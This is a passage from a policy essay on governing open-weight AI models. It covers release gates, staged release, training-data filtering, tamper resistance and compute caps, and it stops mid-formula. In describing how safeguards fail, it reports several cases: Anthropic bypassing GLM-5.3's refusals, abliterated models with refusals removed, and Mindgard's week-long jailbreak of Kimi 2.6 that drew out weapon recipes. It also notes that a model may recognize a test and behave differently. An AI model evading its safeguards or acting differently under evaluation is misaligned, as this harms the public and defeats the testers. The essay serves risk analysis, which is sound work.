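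A promise of resilience can weaken that restraint. Simons and colleagues note that technology companies have used the word in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. This use makes the spread of AI seem inevitable and leaves everyone else to adjust. A developer can release a model now and point to a DNA-screening law that a parliament may pass later. It can also argue that open release itself makes society more resilient by equipping defenders. The November framework makes the same argument but adds that the net risk falls only if defenses improve and spread faster than the models improve and attackers gain access to them.

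*Beyond the Binary* proposes combining limits on release with government investment in preparedness. Developers would open a model only when there was credible evidence that its risks could be managed. It also warns against taking comfort from the lack of a catastrophe caused by open-weight models so far, because clear evidence of harm may come too late to act on. Bernardi and colleagues likewise meant adaptation to complement limits on models. Tse and colleagues measure resilience at the time of release, which should rule out counting defenses that nobody has built yet, but they let the developer that wants to publish make the first judgment.

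## Restricting the release of the most capable weights

A release gate would take part of that judgment away from the developer. Developers could publish most weights freely, but would have to meet further conditions before publishing a model above a stated level of dangerous ability. Some supporters of a gate want to protect open models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue that a single serious misuse could turn the public against openness. They want stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggest that some weights might in future go only to verified users with an approved purpose. *Beyond the Binary* makes a similar proposal and reports that developers have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights.

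A threshold is attractive mainly because it leaves most models unrestricted. A university that trains a small translation model can show that it falls far below the limit and publish it the same day. The burden falls on the few developers near the frontier and on people who would have used their best models.

### The last point at which anyone can stop a model

When open-weight models lag closed ones by several months, a closed developer has already tested a model of similar ability and seen how people try to misuse it. With no lag, the open-weight developer doesn't have this evidence to draw on. Its own test may be the first time anyone looks for a danger, and it is also the last point at which anyone can stop the model.

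A wrong test result also does more harm when the weights are open, because nobody can recall them. AISI, as quoted by The Decoder, calls the risk "persistent and irreversible". David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). If he is right, a release gate based on these tests needs a safety margin.

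Suppose a model scores c on a test of a dangerous skill, a determined user could add Δ by training it further, and the threshold is T. The developer should publish only if

c + Δ < T

Δ can be large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a finished base model. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that K3 scored 33 and K3.1 Pro scored 81 on Moonshot's internal test of writing exploits. Moonshot had published K3's weights in the meantime. A gate at 50 would have let K3 through, but three months of further work took it far over the limit. Few attackers have Moonshot's computing power or staff, so Δ would be smaller for most of them.

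The threshold also has to be a fixed level of ability. Moonshot has stated one that is relative to the frontier. It aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Business Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported in October 2026. While open-weight models trail closed ones, a developer that follows this rule publishes only abilities that closed models already have. But a model that matches the frontier doesn't extend it, so with no lag the rule would permit publication on the day a dangerous ability first appears.

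### Mandatory testing

A useful test has to include changes users might make after downloading the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported results from deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines did something similar for Inkling. There is no standard procedure for these tests, and results can depend heavily on the training settings the tester chooses. A poor test may miss a danger, or reward a developer for superficial safeguards that survive only that test.

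The tester also has to decide whom the model might help. Zhang proposes describing each imagined attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. A model may give little help to an amateur working alone for a weekend but a lot to a funded team with a year. For open weights, the tester should probably assume that attackers have plenty of time, since the weights will still be available when fine-tuning is cheaper and better understood.

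OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run such tests. On a test of practical biological knowledge, the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model of the time. Zhang reports that OpenAI thought the release could add some new biological capability. But Özcan and colleagues report that it found no "substantially" greater danger than from existing models, so it released the model. OpenAI was comparing gpt-oss with what others had already released, and a fixed threshold might have led to a different decision.

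A test can block a release only if someone has agreed in advance which result would do so. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, before its weights came out. According to NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. Moonshot published the weights afterwards, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. That decision was defensible, because the institutes had also found K3 well below the frontier. But neither institute could have stopped the release if the result had been worse. Zhang notes that official bodies regard restricting weights as one of the strongest safeguards available but have no clear mechanism for doing it.

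Testing takes weeks and requires paying specialists, which is easier for a large company than a small one. A cheap first screening would solve most of this problem, because only models that come near the threshold would need the expensive tests.

### Staged release and Z.ai's two weeks

In a staged release, which Thinking Machines recommends, the developer widens access step by step and makes the weights available for download last. The developer can watch for unexpected uses at each stage and change its plans. Developers can do this today because it needs no new technology.

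Casper and colleagues also review ways to give people some of the benefits of downloading a model. A developer can keep some layers of the model on its own server, tie the model to particular secure chips, or publish it in encrypted form. None of these methods is ready for a frontier model. In experiments on small models, attackers easily reconstructed small hidden portions. Secure chips add expense, and the encrypted methods work only up to tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

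The best-known staged release of an open-weight model is GLM-5.3. Axios reported that Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026, that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's controls. Z.ai opened the download 14 days later, on the evening of August 28, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), published the next day by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) had given the same date.

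Vetted security partners checked GLM-5.3 during that time, but anyone could already pay to use it on Z.ai's servers. That included attackers, though Z.ai could monitor them and close their accounts.

If defenders get a capable model two weeks before its weights come out, and attackers can't start until then, a software maker that can write and distribute a fix in ten days would avoid exposure entirely. The hospital in the earlier example needed 60 days with a capable model to fix its systems, while attackers needed 7 to prepare, so the same head start would cut its exposure from 53 days to 39. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders longer, with more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. They used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

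The delay helped less with the safeguards Z.ai had meant to strengthen. In September, Anthropic's researchers found them easy to bypass using techniques that failed against Claude models with their usual protections. Anthropic is a competitor and may have judged the safeguards too harshly, but a few more weeks of work on refusals wouldn't have solved the problem, because users can alter the model they download.

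While Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, it published those of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Anthropic later had the smaller model combine two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and about $20 of computing, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A gate has to cover every model that crosses the threshold, including cheaper ones that attract less attention.

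Z.ai announced the length of the hold at the start, so the default was to publish on schedule. Testing can reduce the danger much more if it can lead to a decision not to publish. The license doesn't add much protection after the release either. It requires a security review only from organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. The rule doesn't cover criminals who run the model privately, and they would ignore it anyway.

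### Removing hazardous data before training

In data filtering, a developer searches the training data for hazardous material, such as papers on making pathogens more dangerous, and deletes it before training begins. The model can't easily repeat that material because it never learned it. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in the model and teaches the model not to share it.

Filtering training data is especially useful when open models don't lag behind closed ones, because the developer can do it for every model, whether or not evaluators have found a danger. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The loss of data was a larger drawback, because the filter also discarded many harmless documents. Mistakes are also expensive to correct, because a developer may discover only at the end of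 a long training run that the filter missed something, and might have to train the model again.

The evidence for filtering training data is strongest for whole scientific fields. Filtering has significantly reduced what models know about biological threats, and further training has undone this less easily than it undoes refusals. Filtering works less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness. It can also fail in biology, as when one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss made little difference. It is hard to tell why because developers publish so few details.

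A filtered model can also look up the information it lacks. Researchers gave a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats a textbook or paper with the relevant facts, and it answered questions about them effectively. The developer of a closed model can block such requests, but nobody can block them when a model runs on a private machine. Filtering may still help if a model without that knowledge is worse at finding the right paper or noticing an error in it, as human beginners are. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

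### Moonshot's nine points

Moonshot has published the most informative figures on filtering training data to limit cyber skills. According to the company's account, as summarized in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in its general training data and to security exercises among its reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

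Moonshot then tested the filtered model and an unfiltered version on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. Each version received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to become able to run any code on the target. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one solved 81.0%.

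Nobody had independently verified these results when Moonshot announced them. Outsiders can now download the filtered model, but they would also need the unfiltered one to check the comparison. Even so, Moonshot's report is unusual, because developers rarely publish tests of a model with and without a safety measure. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish such tests too.

If the figures are right, the filtered model fails on 19% of the tasks when given three attempts, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%. But an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 81% within three attempts would mean about 43% per attempt. Five attempts would then succeed about 94% of the time, more than the unfiltered model managed in three. Extra attempts might help less than this, because real tasks differ and some may be beyond the filtered model however often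 it tries. Still, for a skill that an attacker can easily test many times, a difference of nine points is a small obstacle.

The filtered model was also much better than its predecessor, K3, which scored 33. Filtering prevented only about a sixth of the gain that the unfiltered version made over K3. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of cyber skills but doesn't stop it as long as general programming ability keeps improving. There is also evidence from outside Moonshot. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on its own cyber benchmarks and found that the model refused no questions on safety grounds.

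An attacker could also pick a different model. A table reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from another open-weight developer, a score of 85.7% on the same internal test. If that is right, Moonshot's filtering kept its own model from being the best at this task but did not deprive attackers of the capability.

### Why filtering suits biology better

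Much of the hazardous knowledge in biology consists of particular facts, such as which changes make a virus spread more easily or which step in a procedure usually goes wrong. Those facts appear in a limited set of papers. Removing them makes a model somewhat less useful to biologists but has little effect on other tasks, such as writing software or summarizing contracts.

Writing an exploit requires fewer secret facts. The model has to read code, work out what the program will do with an unusual input, write a test and correct its mistakes, as a good programmer does when fixing a bug. Moonshot kept the programming tasks, and its model still solved four-fifths of the problems. To remove much more of the skill, Moonshot would probably have had to make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main reasons people use it.

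Models can also practice more easily in cybersecurity than in biology. A model can run an attack on a computer and learn within seconds whether it worked, so it can relearn a missing skill by trial and error. A biological experiment takes days or weeks and needs a laboratory. Whether filtering can limit hacking ability without damaging defensive work is an open question, according to Casper and colleagues, and Moonshot's result is discouraging early evidence.

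### How long built-in protections last

Developers can also try to make a finished model resist later changes. Tamper-resistant training is meant to ensure that fine-tuning the model to restore a dangerous ability either fails or leaves the model too damaged to be useful.

Researchers measure a defense's resistance to harmful fine-tuning partly in training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps are enough to undo the leading methods of refusal training and "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after training. Inventors of new defenses often claim resistance to thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack those defenses, the best hold for only several hundred steps. The more resistant defenses also tend to make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

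Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most durable protection so far. Models trained this way have withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning on the dangerous subject, but that much fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers may have more trouble getting good training data on the subject, though researchers don't yet know how much of an obstacle that is.

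Very large models are more expensive to alter. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes in a standard format, far more than a home computer can run. But only one person has to alter the model, and everyone else can download the result. Özcan and colleagues count thousands of altered models without safeguards on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, the model seemed potentially better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting prompts designed to get past its safeguards. But NIST (2026) adds that people who run such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. Safeguards are therefore too weak to justify publishing a model that would be dangerous without them, and a gate should apply to the model as it would be after someone had removed its refusals.

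### Keeping hazardous knowledge in a separate part

Modular training is meant to keep hazardous knowledge out of the published weights without discarding it. The developer identifies hazardous documents, as in filtering, but still trains on them in a way that confines what the model learns from them mainly to a designated part of the network. The developer deletes that part before publishing the weights, and can keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted vaccine researchers. With filtering alone, it would have to train two models to serve both the public and the researchers.

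The method depends on keeping hazardous knowledge out of the shared part of the network, but some may end up there, particularly if the developer failed to label some hazardous documents. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can infer general knowledge from pieces scattered through their training data, so a model might reconstruct a dangerous idea from texts that each look harmless. A developer would therefore have to test the published part under fine-tuning, just as it would test a filtered model.

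The removed part also becomes worth stealing, since a thief could add it back to the public weights. Removing it also does little to solve the difficulty with cybersecurity. If exploiting a flaw uses mostly the same abilities as repairing one, the removed part would have to contain much of what makes the model a good programmer.

### When one developer doesn't comply

A single developer can undermine a restriction on release by publishing an equally capable model. OpenAI spent weeks testing gpt-oss, and within weeks afterward DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A developer that delays release may lose users to one that doesn't, and Zhang cites competitive and geopolitical pressure as reasons for any single developer not to hold back.

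Supporters of a gate can reply that it still makes dangerous releases fewer and later. The delay matters more than the number, because an attacker needs only one good model. As an invented example, suppose five developers will each reach a dangerous ability at a random time in the next 12 months, independently of one another. For n such developers, the average wait until the first one gets there is

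12 / (n + 1) months

If all five developers publish immediately, the dangerous weights appear after two months on average. If four comply with a release restriction and one doesn't, they appear after six. The restriction therefore delays public access to the dangerous ability by four months on average, but doesn't prevent it.

That average includes a one-in-five chance that the developer outside the gate gets there first, in which case the gate gains no time. If that developer is usually the leader, the chance is much higher. So whether the strongest open-weight developers comply matters more than how many do. Z.ai and Moonshot have both taken some precautions before publishing, and Colville reports that a DeepSeek researcher said in November that his laboratory was exploring limits on some abilities. None of the three has adopted a gate that would have stopped a release so far.

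A developer that complies can also restore some of the warning time that is lost when open models no longer lag behind closed ones. If it finds a dangerous ability and withholds the weights, it can tell governments and software makers what it found. In the example, they would have four months on average to prepare before the fifth developer published its weights. This works only if the developer reports the finding promptly, because otherwise they would not know to prepare.

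## Controlling training compute instead of releases

Withholding dangerous weights works only if the developer tests its finished model well and then keeps the weights private. Governments could intervene earlier by controlling compute, the computation used to train a model. Officials can count the operations in a planned training run before there is a model to test. They don't need an evaluator to find a danger first, so they can do this even if open-weight models don't lag closed ones at all.

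### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make advanced ones. A small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), and a handful of suppliers provide the machines and memory those factories need. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025) compares the chips to uranium, which gave the states that secured it the power to enforce rules and negotiate treaties.

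Training a model also takes far more chips than running it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster of a few chips to run. A government that acts during training can therefore concentrate on very large data centers, while one that waits until the weights are public has to watch every small cluster in the world.

Requiring developers to register large training runs would also restore some advance warning. If an open-weight developer had to register on the first day of training and published the model six months later, officials would know six months ahead that a large model was coming. If no closed model had already shown what it would be able to do, they would still have to guess which dangers to prepare for.

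### Counting the operations

The computation for the main training run of a language model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only part of their network on each token, so N counts the active parameters and leaves out the rest.

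For example, BestHub's *GLM-5 Unveiled* gives Z.ai's GLM-5 model 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens. That makes

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2.85 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Z.ai could have done this calculation before training began. The result excludes failed runs and all the company's later work on the model.

The EU's AI Act sets a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The US AI Diffusion Framework, which the government has since withdrawn, set one of 10²⁶. GLM-5 falls below both on this estimate, as do Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on Epoch AI's estimates.

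### Reporting rules and chip limits

The mildest use of a training compute threshold is to determine which developers have to report to a regulator, test their models and monitor incidents. A licensing rule would require permission before training starts. Under either rule, regulators would have more work each year as more models crossed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A regulator could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

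Limits on chip sales work without tracking what the buyer trains. They also affect foreign developers who would ignore an American reporting rule. Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports them mainly to keep authoritarian governments from building the most powerful models. He adds that they indirectly reduce misuse by making it harder to train models outside the reach of US law.

### An international cap

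Reporting rules still let developers train large models, and export controls don't restrict the exporting country's own developers, but an international cap on training compute would bind everyone. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The main motive is the fear that humans would lose control of such an AI, but a ban on large training runs would also keep open-weight developers from producing more dangerous models to publish.

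| Computation used in training | Rule under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The limit is low enough that training DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) would have been illegal. People could still use existing models.

To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing chips through company records, intelligence agencies, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. It would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

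A rough calculation shows why 16 chips might be tolerable. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, so a secret run would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same ability by 90%, a secret run could reach that ability in about six months.

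For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more efficient algorithms. They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but expect the cap to fail without them. They think verification is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors could interview those people and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, leaves open which research to prohibit. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that AI systems able to do the research would make restrictions on people far less effective.

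A violator could also spread one training run over many small clusters, each within the limit. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but concedes that a competent adversary might hide them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that international proposals depend on chips that meter their own use and on cryptographic proofs that a training run complied, and that neither works well enough yet for a treaty. Scher and colleagues would start with a less convenient method, inspectors who have physical access to the chips.

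They admit that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this. Their agreement would also mean giving up useful AI and the American lead. They accept these losses partly because they don't trust society's defenses as an alternative. Some AI-assisted weapons may be too hard to defend against, and attackers may get capable models before defenders have finished their repairs.

### How fast a fixed threshold decays

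Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year. An ability that costs 10²⁶ FLOP today then costs 10²⁵ after

t = ln(10) / ln(g) years

After that time, a developer can get the same ability with a run that a threshold just above 10²⁵ would miss.

Estimates of g vary widely. The standard figure of about 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. Their 95% interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 6.3.

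*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates g at 6. It puts models on one scale of ability, uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability extra computation adds, and attributes the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms and data. Three families is a very small sample. The Llama 2 models imply a g of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a g of 20, and the whole range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

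The figures of 16 and 60 come from Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the agreement. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he measured how fast the minimum computation used to reach each level of ability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across levels was a factor of 16 per year, and his weighted average was about 60. He expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

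Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who coauthored the estimate of 6, objected in the comments on Scher's post that a method is unreliable if its results range from 2 to 30,000 depending on the level of ability. He also thought newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, but he agreed that 3 was too low for this kind of progress. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the estimates and gives a best guess of 10.

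| Estimate | g | Stated uncertainty | Years until 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI's essay | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.0 |
| Scher, median | 16 | 2 to 200, around a guess of 20 | 0.8 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 2 to 200, around a guess of 20 | 0.6 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, which is how fast the training compute needed for an ability falls after someone has reached it. Followers can train on a leader's outputs and know the goal is achievable, but developers at the frontier have neither advantage. The catch-up rate is therefore the better guide to how soon a known dangerous ability will require less compute than a threshold. If open-weight developers were themselves at the frontier, a slower rate would be more realistic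 for abilities that no model yet has.

A cap might also slow efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested many of the past decade's innovations in very small training runs and found that together they improved efficiency only about 8-fold, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold gain over the decade. Much of the difference seems to come from a few changes that help more in larger runs, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that is right, developers confined to small runs would gain less from new algorithms than past trends suggest. However, Epoch AI's essay notes that the paper extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. It also attributes much of the measured progress to better training data, which a cap on computation wouldn't restrict.

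Regulators can lower the threshold as algorithms improve. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes an international scheme in which an agency could do this. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (g = 3), the agency would have to divide both the threshold and the size of cluster it leaves unmonitored by 3 every year. Eventually it would be monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. They also cite an estimate that progress can come in jumps, with the transformer alone reducing the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at once.

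### What the count leaves out

There are other reasons to distrust a threshold besides decay. The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Even *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds imprecise and cites her paper.

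Her opponents mostly accept that computation is a rough proxy. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as one tool among many, to use together with tests of what a model can do. Used this way, a threshold can provide the easy first screening that a release gate needs. They also see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms, but a regulator would need to know g to make that adjustment, and estimates of g run from 3 to 60.

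Testing models above the compute threshold is a good answer to the objection that thresholds catch harmless models, because the tests can clear them. It helps less with dangerous models below the threshold, which are never tested. If open models lagged behind closed ones, regulators would have a second chance to catch them, because a similar closed model would already have revealed the danger.

Distillation is one way to stay under a training compute limit. The count covers the student model's training but normally excludes the computation used to train its teacher. Epoch AI's essay cites DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the computation. At g = 3, a saving of that size equals about three years of ordinary progress. A rule could add the teacher's computation to the student's total, but a developer that had secretly copied a foreign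 model would be unlikely to declare it.

A developer can also improve a model's performance without more training by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models that reason at length before answering matched ordinary models trained with ten times the computation on some science and mathematics tests. On such tasks, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁵. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks this could make training-compute thresholds unworkable.

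But Ord also expects open-weight models to matter less if abilities depend on heavy computation at the time of use, because a free download is of little use to someone who can't afford to run it. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of such computation might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. These points offer some reassurance about expensive tasks but little about hacking, since an open-weight model can already carry out a simulated attack for a few dollars.

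GLM-5.3 is the hardest case for this approach, because all its gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training. According to Z.ai's model card, the number of tasks completed within two hours on the timed test of attack development rose from 29 to 105. Z.ai says cyber ability grew faster than it expected.

A rule that applied only when a developer started training a new base model would have missed all of this. A rule that also counted post-training might have missed it too. GLM-5.3 has as many active parameters as GLM-5, so training its base model took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Z.ai used a similar amount of text. Post-training would have had to add another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to cross the EU's threshold. Z.ai's model card gives no figure for post-training compute.

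Besides computation, Z.ai needed a larger and more varied set of practice tasks to train GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company used AI agents to build many of these tasks because its own developers couldn't build enough. A regulator who knew exactly how many operations the training used still wouldn't know what the model learned from the tasks. GLM-5.3 isn't an isolated case, since Moonshot's K3.1 Pro improved similarly over K3, also through post-training.

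MIRI's cap would have worked, but only if it had been in force before Z.ai trained the base model for GLM-5.2, which took several times the permitted computation. By the time the weights were public, most of the computation had been done. Suppose someone could reproduce the tuning with 1% of the base model's computation. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in about four months, and a cluster that small wouldn't have to be monitored under the agreement. The run would still have needed approval, but an attacker wouldn't have applied for it. Memory would be a tighter limit than computation, because the model has 753 billion parameters and 16 H100s can hold little more than its weights, while training needs several times as much memory.

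Regulators should apply a rule to a model's whole lineage, so that a developer has to test every substantially retrained version of a large model, however little compute the retraining used. With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, such a rule would have covered Z.ai, but it can't cover other people who download the weights.

### Whether chip controls hold Chinese developers back

Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, released in January 2025, and an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.4 times as much, to train V4-Pro, released in April 2026. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, it would have grown 7.5-fold over the same 15 months.

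These are two models from one company, and DeepSeek may have chosen to spend less because its methods were efficient. More importantly, the shortage hasn't clearly lengthened the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released in November 2026, even though the controls had been in place for years. The controls seem to limit the size of Chinese training runs more than they limit how capable the resulting models are.

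Amodei's case for the controls is consistent with this. He argues that China can't overtake the US without American chips, even if distillation keeps its developers close behind. Keeping China from overtaking the US would serve his main purpose, but it would do much less for a hospital that needs more than a few months to prepare.

Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. Amodei calls it "rampant", but his company, Anthropic, competes with the companies that would lose the chips. Barnett also treats smuggling as a serious problem, and says it is hard to measure because smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Even a modest number of smuggled chips could matter, because whether a secret training run is possible depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the world's total.

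Chinese developers can also rent chips that stay in other countries, though the US has tightened its rules on this. Renting is a loophole in export controls, because the developer gets the computation without importing a chip, but it can make monitoring easier. Barnett recommends steering small buyers toward rented computing because it keeps chips in a few large data centers that governments can find. Closing the loophole might slow Chinese developers now, but it could also push them toward domestic chips that foreign inspectors can't see.

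### How much time a cap could gain

Suppose the next dangerous ability needs 100 times as much effective compute as today's best models use. If developers keep multiplying their training compute by 5 each year and algorithms improve at g = 3, they reach it in about 20 months. If a cap holds training compute at today's level and only algorithms improve, they reach it in about 50 months. The cap therefore delays the ability by two and a half years, which is enough time for many of the slower defenses. The delay is 10 months at g = 10 and only 4 months at g = 60.

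MIRI's cap would gain more than this, because its limit is far below what the leading developers already use. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute is roughly 500 times the limit. A training run at the limit would need over five years of progress at g = 3 to match Grok 4, or a year and a half at g = 60.

These gains depend on which countries take part. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up in a couple of years.

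A cap on training compute can delay the next crossing of a dangerous capability threshold, giving people time to finish defenses they have already begun. Inspectors at a data center can establish how many operations a training run used, and perhaps which methods, but someone still has to test the model to learn whether it has crossed a threshold, such as being able to write an exploit or help with a pathogen.

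A cap also cannot undo a release. Barnett notes that even if everyone who held a copy of the weights agreed to delete it, nobody knows how to verify that they had.

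## Accepting that a dangerous threshold may be crossed unnoticed

All of these strategies have gaps, so an open-weight model could pass a dangerous capability threshold before anyone who could respond knows it. If open models don't lag behind closed ones, nobody will have seen the danger in a closed model first, and it may go unnoticed until somebody uses the open model to hurt people. One response is to accept that this will sometimes happen and prepare to detect the harm quickly.

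### How a crossing goes unnoticed

Sometimes nobody tests a model. A small developer may lack the money or the interest, and a government's review may leave the model out. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the US review should cover open-weight models, and that developers should reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights.

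A test can also miss a dangerous ability if the evaluator allows too few attempts or provides poor tools, or if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. And if a model refuses to answer any question about pathogens, the evaluator learns little about what the model could do for someone who removed its refusals.

The ability may also appear later, when other people train the model further. Moonshot raised its own exploit-writing score from 33 to 81 by retraining Kimi K3, and an outsider with enough computing power could try something similar without announcing it. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Abliteration removes a model's refusals without teaching it new skills. But no evaluator could carefully test thousands of altered models,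 so one with a new dangerous skill might go unnoticed.

Finally, someone may discover the danger after the weights have spread. Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to ignore its safeguards. By Mindgard's account, the model then gave recipes for chemical weapons and a plan for a biological attack. Mindgard reported this to Moonshot, which had not replied when CBS News published the story. The experiment showed that the model would answer such requests, but not that its instructions would work.

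### How many crossings tests would miss

Let q be the share of relevant models that somebody tests, and s the chance that a test catches a crossing. The share of crossings that everyone misses is

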